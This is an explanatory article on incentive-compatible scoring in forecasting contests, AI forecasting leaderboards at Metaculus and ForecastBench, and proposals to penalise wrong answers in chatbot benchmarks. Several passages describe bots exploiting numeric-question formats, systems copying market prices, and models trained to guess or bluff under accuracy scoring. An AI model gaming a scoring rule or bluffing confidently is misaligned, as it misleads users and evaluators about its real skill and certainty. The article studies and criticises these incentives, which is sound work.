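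Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, I-ELF, which holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. More accurate forecasters have a better chance of winning each lottery, so the most accurate forecaster becomes nearly certain to win the prize as the number of independent events grows. The organiser can also rank all contestants by how many lotteries they win.

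Honesty remains the best strategy only if learning about one event doesn't change contestants' beliefs about another. Basketball games don't quite meet this condition, because learning that Kentucky is stronger than expected changes the forecasts for all of its games.

A tournament is also much too short. With 442 contestants and 63 games, a perfect forecaster would win at most 0.29 lotteries on average, and another contestant would almost certainly win two or more by luck.

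Witkowski and colleagues mention a simpler lottery for play-money prediction markets like those of the Good Judgment Project, which ranked traders by their final balance. The organiser draws one winner, with each trader's chance proportional to their balance. Traders then want to maximise their expected balance rather than their chance of finishing first.

### Needing fewer questions

Frongillo and colleagues asked how many events an organiser needs to find a good forecaster. They showed that I-ELF needs far fewer events than its inventors had proved sufficient, but that the number still grows slightly faster than the number of contestants. They then proposed giving up strict honesty to improve the chance of picking the right winner.

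Their scheme chooses each contestant with a probability proportional to

exp(*η* × total score),

where the organiser chooses the small number *η*. Machine-learning researchers use the same formula to choose among competing predictors. When *η* is large, the top score nearly always wins and contestants have a reason to gamble. When *η* is small, one question changes a contestant's chance of winning almost in proportion to their score on it, so honest reporting is close to the best strategy. In fact, any report more than 4*η* away from a contestant's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do.

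The table shows how many independent yes/no questions are enough to give a contest with 442 entrants a 95% chance of picking a winner whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best. The numbers come from formulas by Frongillo and colleagues. Accuracy here depends on the average squared distance between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities.

| How the organiser picks the winner | How honest contestants will be | Questions that are enough |
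|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | No guarantee | About 1,800, if everyone is honest |
| I-ELF | Honesty is the best strategy | About 2.3 million |
| Random choice with *η* = 0.0025 | Within 0.01 of their beliefs | About 196,000 |

These numbers are worst-case upper limits, so fewer questions may often be enough. But the standard is also low. If the best forecaster knows every true probability, another who is off by 30 percentage points on every question still counts as good enough. Lowering the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 would multiply all three numbers by 100.

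Frongillo and colleagues emphasize that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of contestants, as it does when everyone is honest, but the table shows a difference of about a hundredfold in the constant factor. In a real tournament, the scheme would pick the winner almost at random. If one entry beat another by 0.02 per game over 63 games, it would be only 0.3% more likely to win with *η* at 0.0025.

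### When the highest score is nearly honest

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the prize goes to the highest score, a forecaster who is far ahead can benefit from hedging, however many questions there are. A large number of questions therefore does not always make contestants honest, although organisers who keep this prize rule often assume it does.

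In their example, one forecaster knows the true chance of each event, and all the others know nothing and say 50%. Suppose the true chance is always 90% for one side, which only the informed forecaster can identify. An honest report of 90% gets a better Brier score than the others if more than 70% of the events go the expected way. A report of 70% needs only more than 60% to go that way. The hedged report therefore wins whenever the honest one does, and also when between 60% and 70% of the events go the expected way.

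With 40 events, however, the honest forecaster already has a 99.96% chance of winning. Hedging removes most of the remaining risk but hardly changes who wins. Monroe and colleagues likewise suspect that the best forecaster usually wins even when the reports are far from honest. But hedging harms the forecasts, which understate the informed forecaster's confidence by 20 points.

They also prove a more encouraging result for two closely matched forecasters. Suppose each puts their own chance of winning between roughly 20% and 80%, and is unsure enough about the events and the rival's reports. The final margin could then fall almost anywhere within a wide range, and a small change in a forecaster's score changes their chance of winning proportionally. Maximizing the chance of winning is then nearly the same as maximizing the expected score. The limit on how far reports can stray from beliefs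 shrinks slowly as questions are added, and halving it takes about 16 times as many questions.

The organiser can use this approach without changing the rules. But it depends on the contestants staying close. If one of them is even slightly more skilled, both will know who is ahead once the contest has run long enough. The proof also covers only two forecasters. In a larger group each has to beat the best of all the others, which brings back the temptation to exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing less on the leaderboard during a contest, so that contestants are less sure whether they are far ahead or far behind.

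### Scoring against other forecasters

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no significant contest that has used either kind of lottery. They think one reason is that organisers don't want to pick winners at random. Their own scheme, WOMAC ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd"), is deterministic and is meant to remove the luck that comes from scoring forecasts against a single outcome.

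To score a contestant on one question, the organiser takes the other contestants who did best on the remaining questions, for example the top 5%, and averages their forecasts for this question. The contestant's penalty is the squared distance between their own forecast and that average. The contestant with the lowest total penalty wins.

Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, a forecaster says 6%, and it happens. The ordinary Brier score for this excellent forecast is 0.88. If the best of the other forecasters said 4% on average, the WOMAC penalty is only 0.0004.

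Srinivasan and colleagues support the idea with two proofs. The first shows that if an organiser could score forecasts against the true probabilities, honesty would be an equilibrium for a broad range of beliefs, so nobody could gain by misreporting while everyone else was honest. The second shows that a less noisy estimate of the true probabilities makes the best forecaster more likely to win. They do not prove that WOMAC itself makes contestants honest. WOMAC is deterministic, so by the theorem of Witkowski and colleagues it can't be strictly incentive-compatible.

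The WOMAC scheme was tested on two past competitions, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. In each, forecasters' scores on 150 random samples of questions were compared with their Brier scores on ten other questions. WOMAC scores predicted later Brier scores better than earlier Brier scores did. This supports using the scheme to find skilled forecasters, but it can't show how people would behave if they knew about it, because the contestants had entered under ordinary rules.

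The main risk is that contestants will try to predict each other's forecasts. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the organiser chooses the comparison group for its accuracy rather than its popularity. But a better-informed forecaster who believes an outcome is 90% likely, and expects the best of the others to average 60%, still minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 60%. The scheme works best when the top contestants have similar information, and could penalize someone who knows something new.

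### What carries over to AI leaderboards

AI benchmarks can have thousands of questions, which makes exaggerating confidence on every answer a poor strategy when a leaderboard scores stated probabilities. Suppose each of a model's answers has a 70% chance of being right and the model honestly reports 70% confidence, but its developer changes it to claim certainty. Under the Brier score, the altered model beats the honest one only if more than 85% of the answers turn out to be right. The chance of that is 15% with 10 independent questions, 0.3% with 63, and practically zero with 1,000.

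A developer could exaggerate on only a few questions, but would gain less. Claiming certainty on ten questions out of 1,000 improves the average Brier score by at most 0.0009. Such a gamble can decide first place only when the leading models are almost tied.

The ties at the top call for caution because first place brings most of the attention. They also mean that a larger benchmark may not identify the best model. Under Frongillo and colleagues' formula for honest contestants, about 150,000 questions are enough to select a model within 0.01 of the best among 100 with 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, but a few thousand do not guarantee that result.

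Most AI leaderboards score models on accuracy, which would reward guessing even if first place brought no extra attention. Changing the rewards for top places would not help until the scoring rule also changed.

Kaggle's two-entry rule is a more direct warning for AI leaderboards. A developer who can submit several versions and keep the best result can take risks with some of them without penalty. An organiser can prevent this by asking developers to name one version before they see any scores, much as Kaggle's contestants had to select one entry in 2026.

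A lottery is harder to adapt to AI leaderboards because an organiser can raffle off prize money but not public attention. If the organiser publishes the scores, customers will look at the highest one, whichever model wins the lottery. If the organiser publishes only the lottery's ranking, the same models could appear in a different order with each new draw, and customers could not compare them.

WOMAC avoids that problem, but it would work poorly for questions with a known, reliable answer. Scoring a model against the average of other models makes sense when the recorded outcome is noisy, as it is for a forecast of a single event. For a factual question, this would replace a correct answer with an estimate. If the leading models had learned the same mistake, a model that avoided it would lose points.

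For most leaderboards, a more practical step is to make first place matter less. An organiser can list models as tied when chance could explain the difference between their scores, so that a lucky gamble no longer puts one model alone at the top. If there is prize money, the organiser can use a formula to divide it among many contestants, as the forecasting website Metaculus does.

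## AI forecasting leaderboards at Metaculus and ForecastBench

Most AI leaderboards mark answers right or wrong, but those at Metaculus and ForecastBench score the probabilities that systems give to future events. Metaculus runs tournaments in which forecasting bots compete with one another and with people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. The systems can't have memorised the answers, because the events haven't happened yet, but the organisers may have to wait months for results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) argues that testing forecasts is appreciably harder than testing knowledge of the past or present.

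### How Metaculus scores a forecast

Metaculus bases its scores on the log score, which it considers better for one of its aims, forecasting rare events with large consequences. Its *Scores FAQ* describes two versions.

The Baseline score compares a forecast with a fixed one that gives every outcome the same probability. For a yes/no question it is

100 × (1 + log₂ *p*),

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right outcome would score 100. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the worst score to −897. Like the log score, it is strictly proper.

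The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question:

100 × (ln *p* − average of ln *p* among the other forecasters).

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 30%. If the event happens, the first forecaster's log score is −0.223 and the other two average −0.857, so the first forecaster's Peer score is 100 times the difference, or 63.4.

| Forecast | Baseline, event happens | Peer, event happens | Baseline, event doesn't happen | Peer, event doesn't happen |
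|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67.8 | 63.4 | −132.2 | −97.3 |
| 60% | 26.3 | 20.3 | −32.2 | 6.7 |
| 30% | −73.7 | −83.7 | 48.5 | 90.6 |

Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. The forecaster who said 60% gets a positive Peer score whichever way the question resolves, but forecasters still do best in expectation by reporting what they believe, because they can't change their rivals' log scores. Someone who believes the probability is 80% expects a Peer score of 31 for saying so and only 22 for saying 60%.

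Metaculus averages these scores over the time a question is scheduled to stay open, and counts any time before a forecaster's first forecast as zero. If the forecaster who said 30% had joined halfway through, their Peer score would have been −41.9 or 45.3 instead of −83.7 or 90.6. A skipped question also counts as zero, which is the Baseline score for a 50% forecast and the average Peer score of all the forecasters.

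When a question closes early because the event has happened, Metaculus gives each remaining day a score of zero. This fixes the flaw in the Good Judgment Project's daily averages, which gave too much weight to the days before an early close. Bot tournaments avoid the problem by using "spot" scores, which count only the forecast in place when the question closes.

### From scores to prizes

Metaculus ranks contestants by the sum of their Peer scores, and gives less weight to some questions whose outcomes are closely related. Each contestant's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that sum, and those with a negative sum get nothing. If three contestants finish with 600, 300 and −900, the first two receive 80% and 20% of the money.

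Metaculus squares the sum because, as Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring*, prizes proportional to the sum itself would have given everybody a very small amount. When Metaculus applied the squared formula to past tournaments, the best forecaster received 21% of the money on average and the top ten received 73%. Someone who joins halfway through, and so earns half the points, gets about a quarter of the prize they would otherwise have won.

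Squaring weakens the incentive to be honest. Let *S* be the total a forecaster expects from all the other questions and *x* their score on this one. If the questions are independent, the part of the expected square that depends on this question is

2*S* × (expected *x*) + (expected *x*²).

The first term rewards honesty, because an honest report gives the best expected score. The second rewards large scores of either sign, which encourages gambling. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely while everyone else says 60%, and that the others' totals hardly change. The forecaster's best report is about 83% when *S* is 600 and about 80.4% when *S* is 4,000. Metaculus describes the scheme as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, and the calculation supports this for forecasters who expect a high total.

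Forecasters who expect to score near or below zero have a reason to gamble, since only a lucky run would win them anything. In tournaments that end after 1 June 2025, Metaculus pays no prize below $50 and gives that money to higher-scoring forecasters. Someone who expects to earn slightly less than 1% of a $5,000 pool therefore also has a reason to gamble. Metaculus awards medals to the top performers too, so a contestant may care more about rank than about expected score.

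### The incentive problems Sempere listed

In 2020, Sempere and a co-author listed ways that forecasting contests reward the wrong behavior. For example, paying only the top few places encourages exaggerated forecasts, as Kaggle's contestants found. Metaculus has reduced this problem by dividing the prize money among many people.

Metaculus's Peer score also removes much of the incentive to pick easy questions. If everyone says 99.9% on whether the sun will rise tomorrow, they all get a Peer score of zero. Sylvain calculates that five such questions would raise a contestant's total Baseline score from 1,200 to 1,700 but leave the Peer total at 600. Contestants still gain most by choosing questions on which they think the others are badly wrong. Sempere wrote that this can be a problem but need not be.

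Adding scores instead of averaging them gives contestants a reason to answer more questions. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, a bot called futuresearch had an average score high enough for the top five but finished 41st because it answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* notes that the bot may have been lucky on those 51.

Metaculus has done less about forecasters' reluctance to share information. Because Peer scores add up to zero, a contestant who helps a rival lowers everyone else's score, including their own. With 1,000 contestants, helping one of them barely lowers the helper's score, but a useful public comment may help hundreds. Sempere warned that contestants could also post misleading information, though in practice Metaculus' users did collaborate. One remedy on the 2020 list was to pay a group for the quality of its joint forecast. In a small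 version of this, Metaculus will add $2,500 to the prize pool of the autumn 2026 Metaculus Cup if the users' combined forecast beats a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras.

### Bots against professionals

FutureEval is Metaculus' series of bot tournaments. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. The professionals had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the remaining questions. It then pooled the forecasts within each group, using the median for yes/no questions. Choosing the bots on separate questions kept luck on the shared questions from affecting the selection.

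The score comparing bots with professionals is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave to what happened to the probability the professionals gave it. A negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for six seasons.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Clear win for professionals? |
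|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A gap of 0.26 points is about the difference between giving 70% and 69.8% to the outcome that occurred, while a gap of 20 points is about the difference between 70% and 57%. If the teams were equal, chance would produce a gap at least as large as this summer's about 94% of the time. The result is a statistical tie, but it doesn't prove the teams are equally good. The spring data, for instance, were compatible with anything from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots.

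Among individual forecasters in the summer, human professionals took the first four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot by the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points on 20 August. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cited the Cup as an example of AI forecasters equalling or beating the best people. The autumn Cup started on 28 August and runs until 1 January 2027, so it has no final result yet. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck can affect the rankings a lot.

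Some reported placings make bots look better than they are. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' own bots finished 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But it was also 33rd of the 54 contestants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Most of the contestants it beat had skipped at least a quarter of them.

### How ForecastBench compares systems on different questions

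ForecastBench asks 500 questions in each round. Half are market questions from forecasting websites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. Developers enter new systems at different times, so the systems answer different questions, and plain Brier scores would favor systems that got easy questions.

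The Forecasting Research Institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score, as its *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains. For a market question on its main leaderboard, the estimate is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Suppose one system scores 0.20 on questions where the market scored 0.22, and another scores 0.08 where the market scored 0.05. Their adjusted scores are −0.02 and 0.03. Lower is better, so the first system ranks higher despite its worse Brier score.

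Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. For example, system X scores 0.10 on question 1 and 0.20 on question 2, for an average of 0.15, while system Y scores 0.25 on question 2 and 0.30 on question 3, for an average of 0.275. Y is only 0.05 worse on the question they share. If that gap is the same on every question, X would have scored 0.25 on question 3, and most of the difference between their averages arises because Y got harder questions.

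The adjustment works well in the institute's simulations. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true one, against 0.81 for Metaculus' Peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. However, the adjustment gives too much credit to systems with many hard market questions, because when the market's Brier score rises by 0.10 from one question to another, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.07. Dominus found that this hardly affected the superforecasters' result.

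Subtracting the market's score leaves honesty as the best strategy, as it did when the weather service compared forecasters' Brier scores with its computer's.

#### The Brier Index

ForecastBench publishes its results as a Brier Index, on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. To calculate it for market questions, the institute adds the average difficulty of all market questions to a system's adjusted score, takes the square root, subtracts the root from 1 and multiplies by 100. In August 2026 the superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions was −0.0173 and the average difficulty was 0.0769. The sum is 0.0596, its square root is 0.244, and the index is 75.6.

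A reader pointed out that taking the square root of the Brier score can make it improper. On a single question, the result is the absolute error, which rewards forecasts of 0 or 1. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the mistake but explained that the ranking is unaffected because it takes the square root only after averaging, so a system with a better average still ranks higher.

The index is also hard to compare across dates. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. Their adjusted score did not change, but the average difficulty of the market questions rose by 37%. The adjusted score would have been better to quote.

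In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* names a system by the company Cassi AI as the best and says it also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The differences could easily have been due to chance.

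The superforecasters had answered only one set of questions, two years earlier, so the comparison relies heavily on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had raised this objection in April. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same limitation and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

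### Copying the crowd

A system can score well on a market question by repeating the market price. This can be honest, since a forecaster with no other information should probably believe the price, and a proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. The score fairly measures the forecast's quality, but it is little evidence of whether the system could have produced the forecast without the price.

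On its main leaderboard, ForecastBench shows systems the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus calculates that a system that submitted this price unchanged would have had a market index of 70.9 in August 2026. Three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better. The institute ran its own models with and without the price. Their median index was 68.1 with it, lower than if they had copied it, and 51.5 without it, so most of their apparent skill came from the price.

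Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts against the newer price on the due date. This is a harder standard than the price the systems were given, which was ten days older and less accurate. Of the 527 sets, 442 were significantly worse than the newer price, and none was clearly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. Each would pass if it were the only set tested, and other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the analysis.

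A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that the system copied that price. The system may have reached a similar number from the same news, or looked up a live price. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

ForecastBench's main response to copying the market price is the difficulty adjustment, under which a forecaster can finish above the market only by outperforming it. A forecaster who always submitted the due-date price would get an adjusted score of exactly zero. The institute also has a separate leaderboard for models that don't receive the price, but told Dominus that it planned to retire that leaderboard. Dominus recommends marking a pure copier's score on the main leaderboard so that readers can see how much each system adds. Early on, according to slides by ForecastBench (2025), the organisers scored market questions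 against the crowd's forecast until the outcome was known. A copier could therefore look nearly perfect for months.

Metaculus instead tries to hide the crowd's forecast. Sempere noted in 2020 that a new user who always copied it could reach the top 100 within a few months. Copying is still tempting because the crowd's average Peer score is 14.8, high enough for the top ten in every two-year period since 2016. Many tournament questions therefore start with a period when nobody can see the crowd's forecast. Metaculus can also score only the forecast each person has in place when that period ends. In FutureEval, it kept the professionals' forecasts hidden from the bots throughout.

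Hiding the crowd's forecast tests a system's independent skill better, but someone who wants the best possible forecast would let the system use the market price. The two leaderboards therefore measure partly different abilities.

### Do bots hedge or exaggerate?

There is little direct evidence that bot makers misreport to win. After the spring tournament, Metaculus asked them what others could learn from their experience. They recommended ways to avoid overconfidence but disagreed about whether to adjust a bot's forecasts afterwards, for example by extremizing them. Metaculus also compared 33 features of the bots with their results, but any relationships it found could be due to chance, so the survey can't show whether such adjustments helped. A bot maker who extremizes may be correcting a model that is too cautious, as the Good Judgment Project did with its pooled forecasts.

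The spring results are weak evidence that the professionals gave more extreme probabilities than the bots. The professionals beat the bot team on 64% of the shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Under the log score, forecasters who give more extreme probabilities often win by a little and occasionally lose by a lot. The same pattern could also arise if the two teams had different information. Metaculus did not extremize either team's forecast, so the comparison doesn't show whether extremizing would have helped the bots.

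Bot makers have exploited the format of numeric questions. Forecasters answer these with a probability curve over the possible values, and their score depends on the curve's height at the true value. If the question asks how many aircraft Airbus delivered in a month, the answer must be a whole number. Some bots put all their probability in narrow spikes on the whole numbers, which raised their scores without making them better at predicting deliveries. Metaculus calls the result a "porcupine distribution". The spikes are honest, because fractions are impossible, but people had to draw their curves on a screen and could not match them. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format with a fixed list of outcomes when it notices the problem.

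Metaculus also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, which protects careless bots. A bot that doesn't submit another forecast scores zero, whereas the rejected one might have lost it hundreds of points.

Both leaderboards can use proper scoring rules because the organiser fixes the possible outcomes before anyone answers. Every system gets the same question, such as whether OpenAI will file to sell its shares by a certain date, and none can replace it with an easier one. A chatbot, by contrast, usually writes its own answer and then states how likely that answer is to be right. Asked when a composer was born, it can say "1685" with 60% confidence or "the seventeenth century" with 95%. Both probabilities may be honest, but they belong to different claims, so the organiser has to decide how much credit each answer deserves before scoring the confidence.

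## The proposal to state error penalties in benchmark questions

Kalai and colleagues propose a way to reward chatbots for being honest about uncertainty without asking them for a probability. Each question states how many points a wrong answer loses, and the model either answers or says "I don't know". Its choice shows whether its confidence is above or below a known level. The group proposed this in a September 2025 preprint and tested it in the version that Nature published in April 2026. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which had recently released a model that abstained far more than its predecessor and would benefit from this scoring.

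### Why benchmarks reward guessing

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model at this stage will make errors even if the text contains none. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthday of a person mentioned only in one obituary, and the model can't reliably tell the true date from 364 plausible alternatives. In a simplified setting, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. It rarely gets a country's capital wrong because capitals appear so often. Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, and this is when it can learn to say "I don't know".

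Accuracy scoring works against this lesson. To see how common such scoring was, Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing benchmarks, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam use their own questions. The four leaderboards used ten benchmarks in total.

| How the benchmark grades answers | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
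|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
| Comparison with a recorded answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | None |
| A mixture of these two methods | BIG-Bench Hard, Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Automatic check that the text follows instructions | IFEval | None |
| Software tests | SWE-bench | None |
| Marks out of ten from a language model | WildBench | Some |

Even WildBench may favor guessing. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a response that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly made-up answer. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept wrong answers, which slightly increases the expected score from bluffing.

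Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. The wider HELM project has hundreds of tests, and in a few of them "I don't know" is the right answer. One describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb. But in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) finds that four other well-known benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, also give no credit for abstaining.

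Ravikumar describes two ways that right-or-wrong scoring can encourage guessing. Developers may use benchmark scores to choose between models, which favors those that guess. They may also train a model on a benchmark's questions with the same right-or-wrong reward, which teaches it to guess. Ravikumar cites a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues in which extra training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, though that figure comes from only two pairs of models.

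### A small penalty reverses the SimpleQA ranking

In the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues report, OpenAI's o4-mini got two more answers right per 100 questions than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, but 49 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, their scores per 100 questions are 24 − 75*L* and 22 − 26*L*. gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher whenever *L* is more than 2/49, or about 0.041. o4-mini is better only for someone who would accept more than 24 extra wrong answers to get one more right.

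With a penalty of 1, the scores are −51 and −4. Both models would then have done better to abstain on every question.

For the Nature article, Kalai and colleagues ran both models again. This time o4-mini led by more on accuracy, with 20.6% right against the newer model's 16.0%, and the error penalty needed to reverse the order was about 0.08. They then told the models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. The newer model's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and it moved ahead on accuracy, with 21.8% right against 20.2%.

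The newer model had scored lower because it guessed less often, not because it had less knowledge. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points when it answered another 61.7% of the questions, so about 9% of the additional answers were right. Withholding those answers would be sensible in ordinary use, but the model lost first place by doing so.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs *L*. A model that is right with probability *p* expects an answer to earn

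*p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

This is positive when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), which Kalai and colleagues call the correctness threshold, *t*. Penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

Penalties for wrong answers are not new. Kalai and colleagues cite work from 1970 on the trade-off between errors and abstentions, and several university entrance exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for errors. Their proposal adds that the penalty should be stated in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. They also want this done in the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards, because a separate test of honesty has little influence if all the others still reward guessing.

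If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure will do badly if the penalty is 1, and one that answers whenever it is 50% sure will do badly if the penalty is 9. If the penalty is stated, the same model can adapt to both. Developers who disagree about how harmful errors are can still accept the result, because each question includes its own penalty. Kalai and colleagues call answering only when confidence exceeds the stated threshold *behavioral calibration*. An organiser can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers at different thresholds.

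The organiser can also express the penalty as a reward for abstaining. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention *t* and an error 0. If *t* is 0.75, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the penalty version, so models rank the same on both scales at any given threshold. Kalai and colleagues used the reward version in their main experiment because they thought the incentive was easier to understand.

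Mistakes in the answer key lower scores more when penalties are high. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU questions. If the recorded answer were wrong in every one of those cases, a model that answered every question correctly would be marked right on only 93.5% of them. It would score 0.87 with a penalty of 1, but only 0.35 with a penalty of 9. An organiser who wants to use high penalties therefore needs a test with fewer errors in its answer key.

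### An experiment with four models

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In this method, a model answered each question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't.

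The table shows each model's average score without the method and then with it.

| Model | Hidden rubric, no penalty | Stated rubric, no penalty | Hidden rubric, penalty 1 | Stated rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
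| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the method lowered for every model even though it also prevented many errors. The share of wrong answers (accuracy minus the penalty-1 score) fell from about 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer seeking a high place on an accuracy leaderboard would still have had a reason to reject the method.

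When the question stated the rubric, the method raised every model's score at all four penalties. With no penalty the gains were only one or two points, but they were too consistent to be due to chance.

The result with no penalty needs care because the method was different. The question included an instruction never to abstain, so when a model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining. A developer who knew that a leaderboard used accuracy could have a model do this even if the question didn't state the rubric. Stating the rubric means the developer doesn't have to build a special version for the test. The method also improved all four scores at a penalty of 1 when the rubric was hidden, so a penalty alone would have been enough to encourage it.

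Stating the rubric also made the ranking fairer. With a hidden rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points less accurate than GPT-5 and Grok 4. When the question included an instruction to guess for all the models, the gap shrank to 4 points with GPT-5 and 3 with Grok 4, so most of the original difference came from Claude guessing less often.

With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, or fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models were therefore overconfident, or they answered even when their confidence was below the threshold.

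Even so, the unaided models did better when they knew the penalty. At a penalty of 1, stating it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. In the Pittsburgh experiment by Danz and colleagues, by contrast, detailed information about payoffs made students report less honestly. But the tasks differed, because the students had to state a number and could misreport it slightly and lose little, whereas the models only had to decide whether to answer.

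### From thresholds to the Brier score

An open rubric doesn't require models to report a probability, but it is closely related to the Brier score. Suppose an organiser asks the same question at thresholds *t* spread evenly from 0 to 1, and gives 1 point for a correct answer, *t* points for an abstention and 0 for an error. A model with confidence *q* in its answer will answer when *t* is below *q* and abstain when *t* is above it. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

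The thresholds below *q* make up a share *q* of the total, and the model earns *y* at each of them, which contributes *qy* to the average. Above *q* it earns *t* each time, which contributes (1 − *q*²)/2. The average score is therefore

*qy* + (1 − *q*²)/2 = ½ [1 + *y* − (*q* − *y*)²].

The last term in the brackets is the Brier loss. Averaged over all thresholds, the score under an open rubric is (1 + correctness − Brier loss)/2. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived the same result in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, using a scale twice as wide.

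For example, a model that is 70% sure and answers only at thresholds below 70% has an expected average score of 0.745. If it answers at every threshold, as though it were certain, its expected score is 0.70, and if it always abstains it gets 0.50. To get the best average, a model has to behave as if it were reporting its real probability to a weather service that uses the Brier score.

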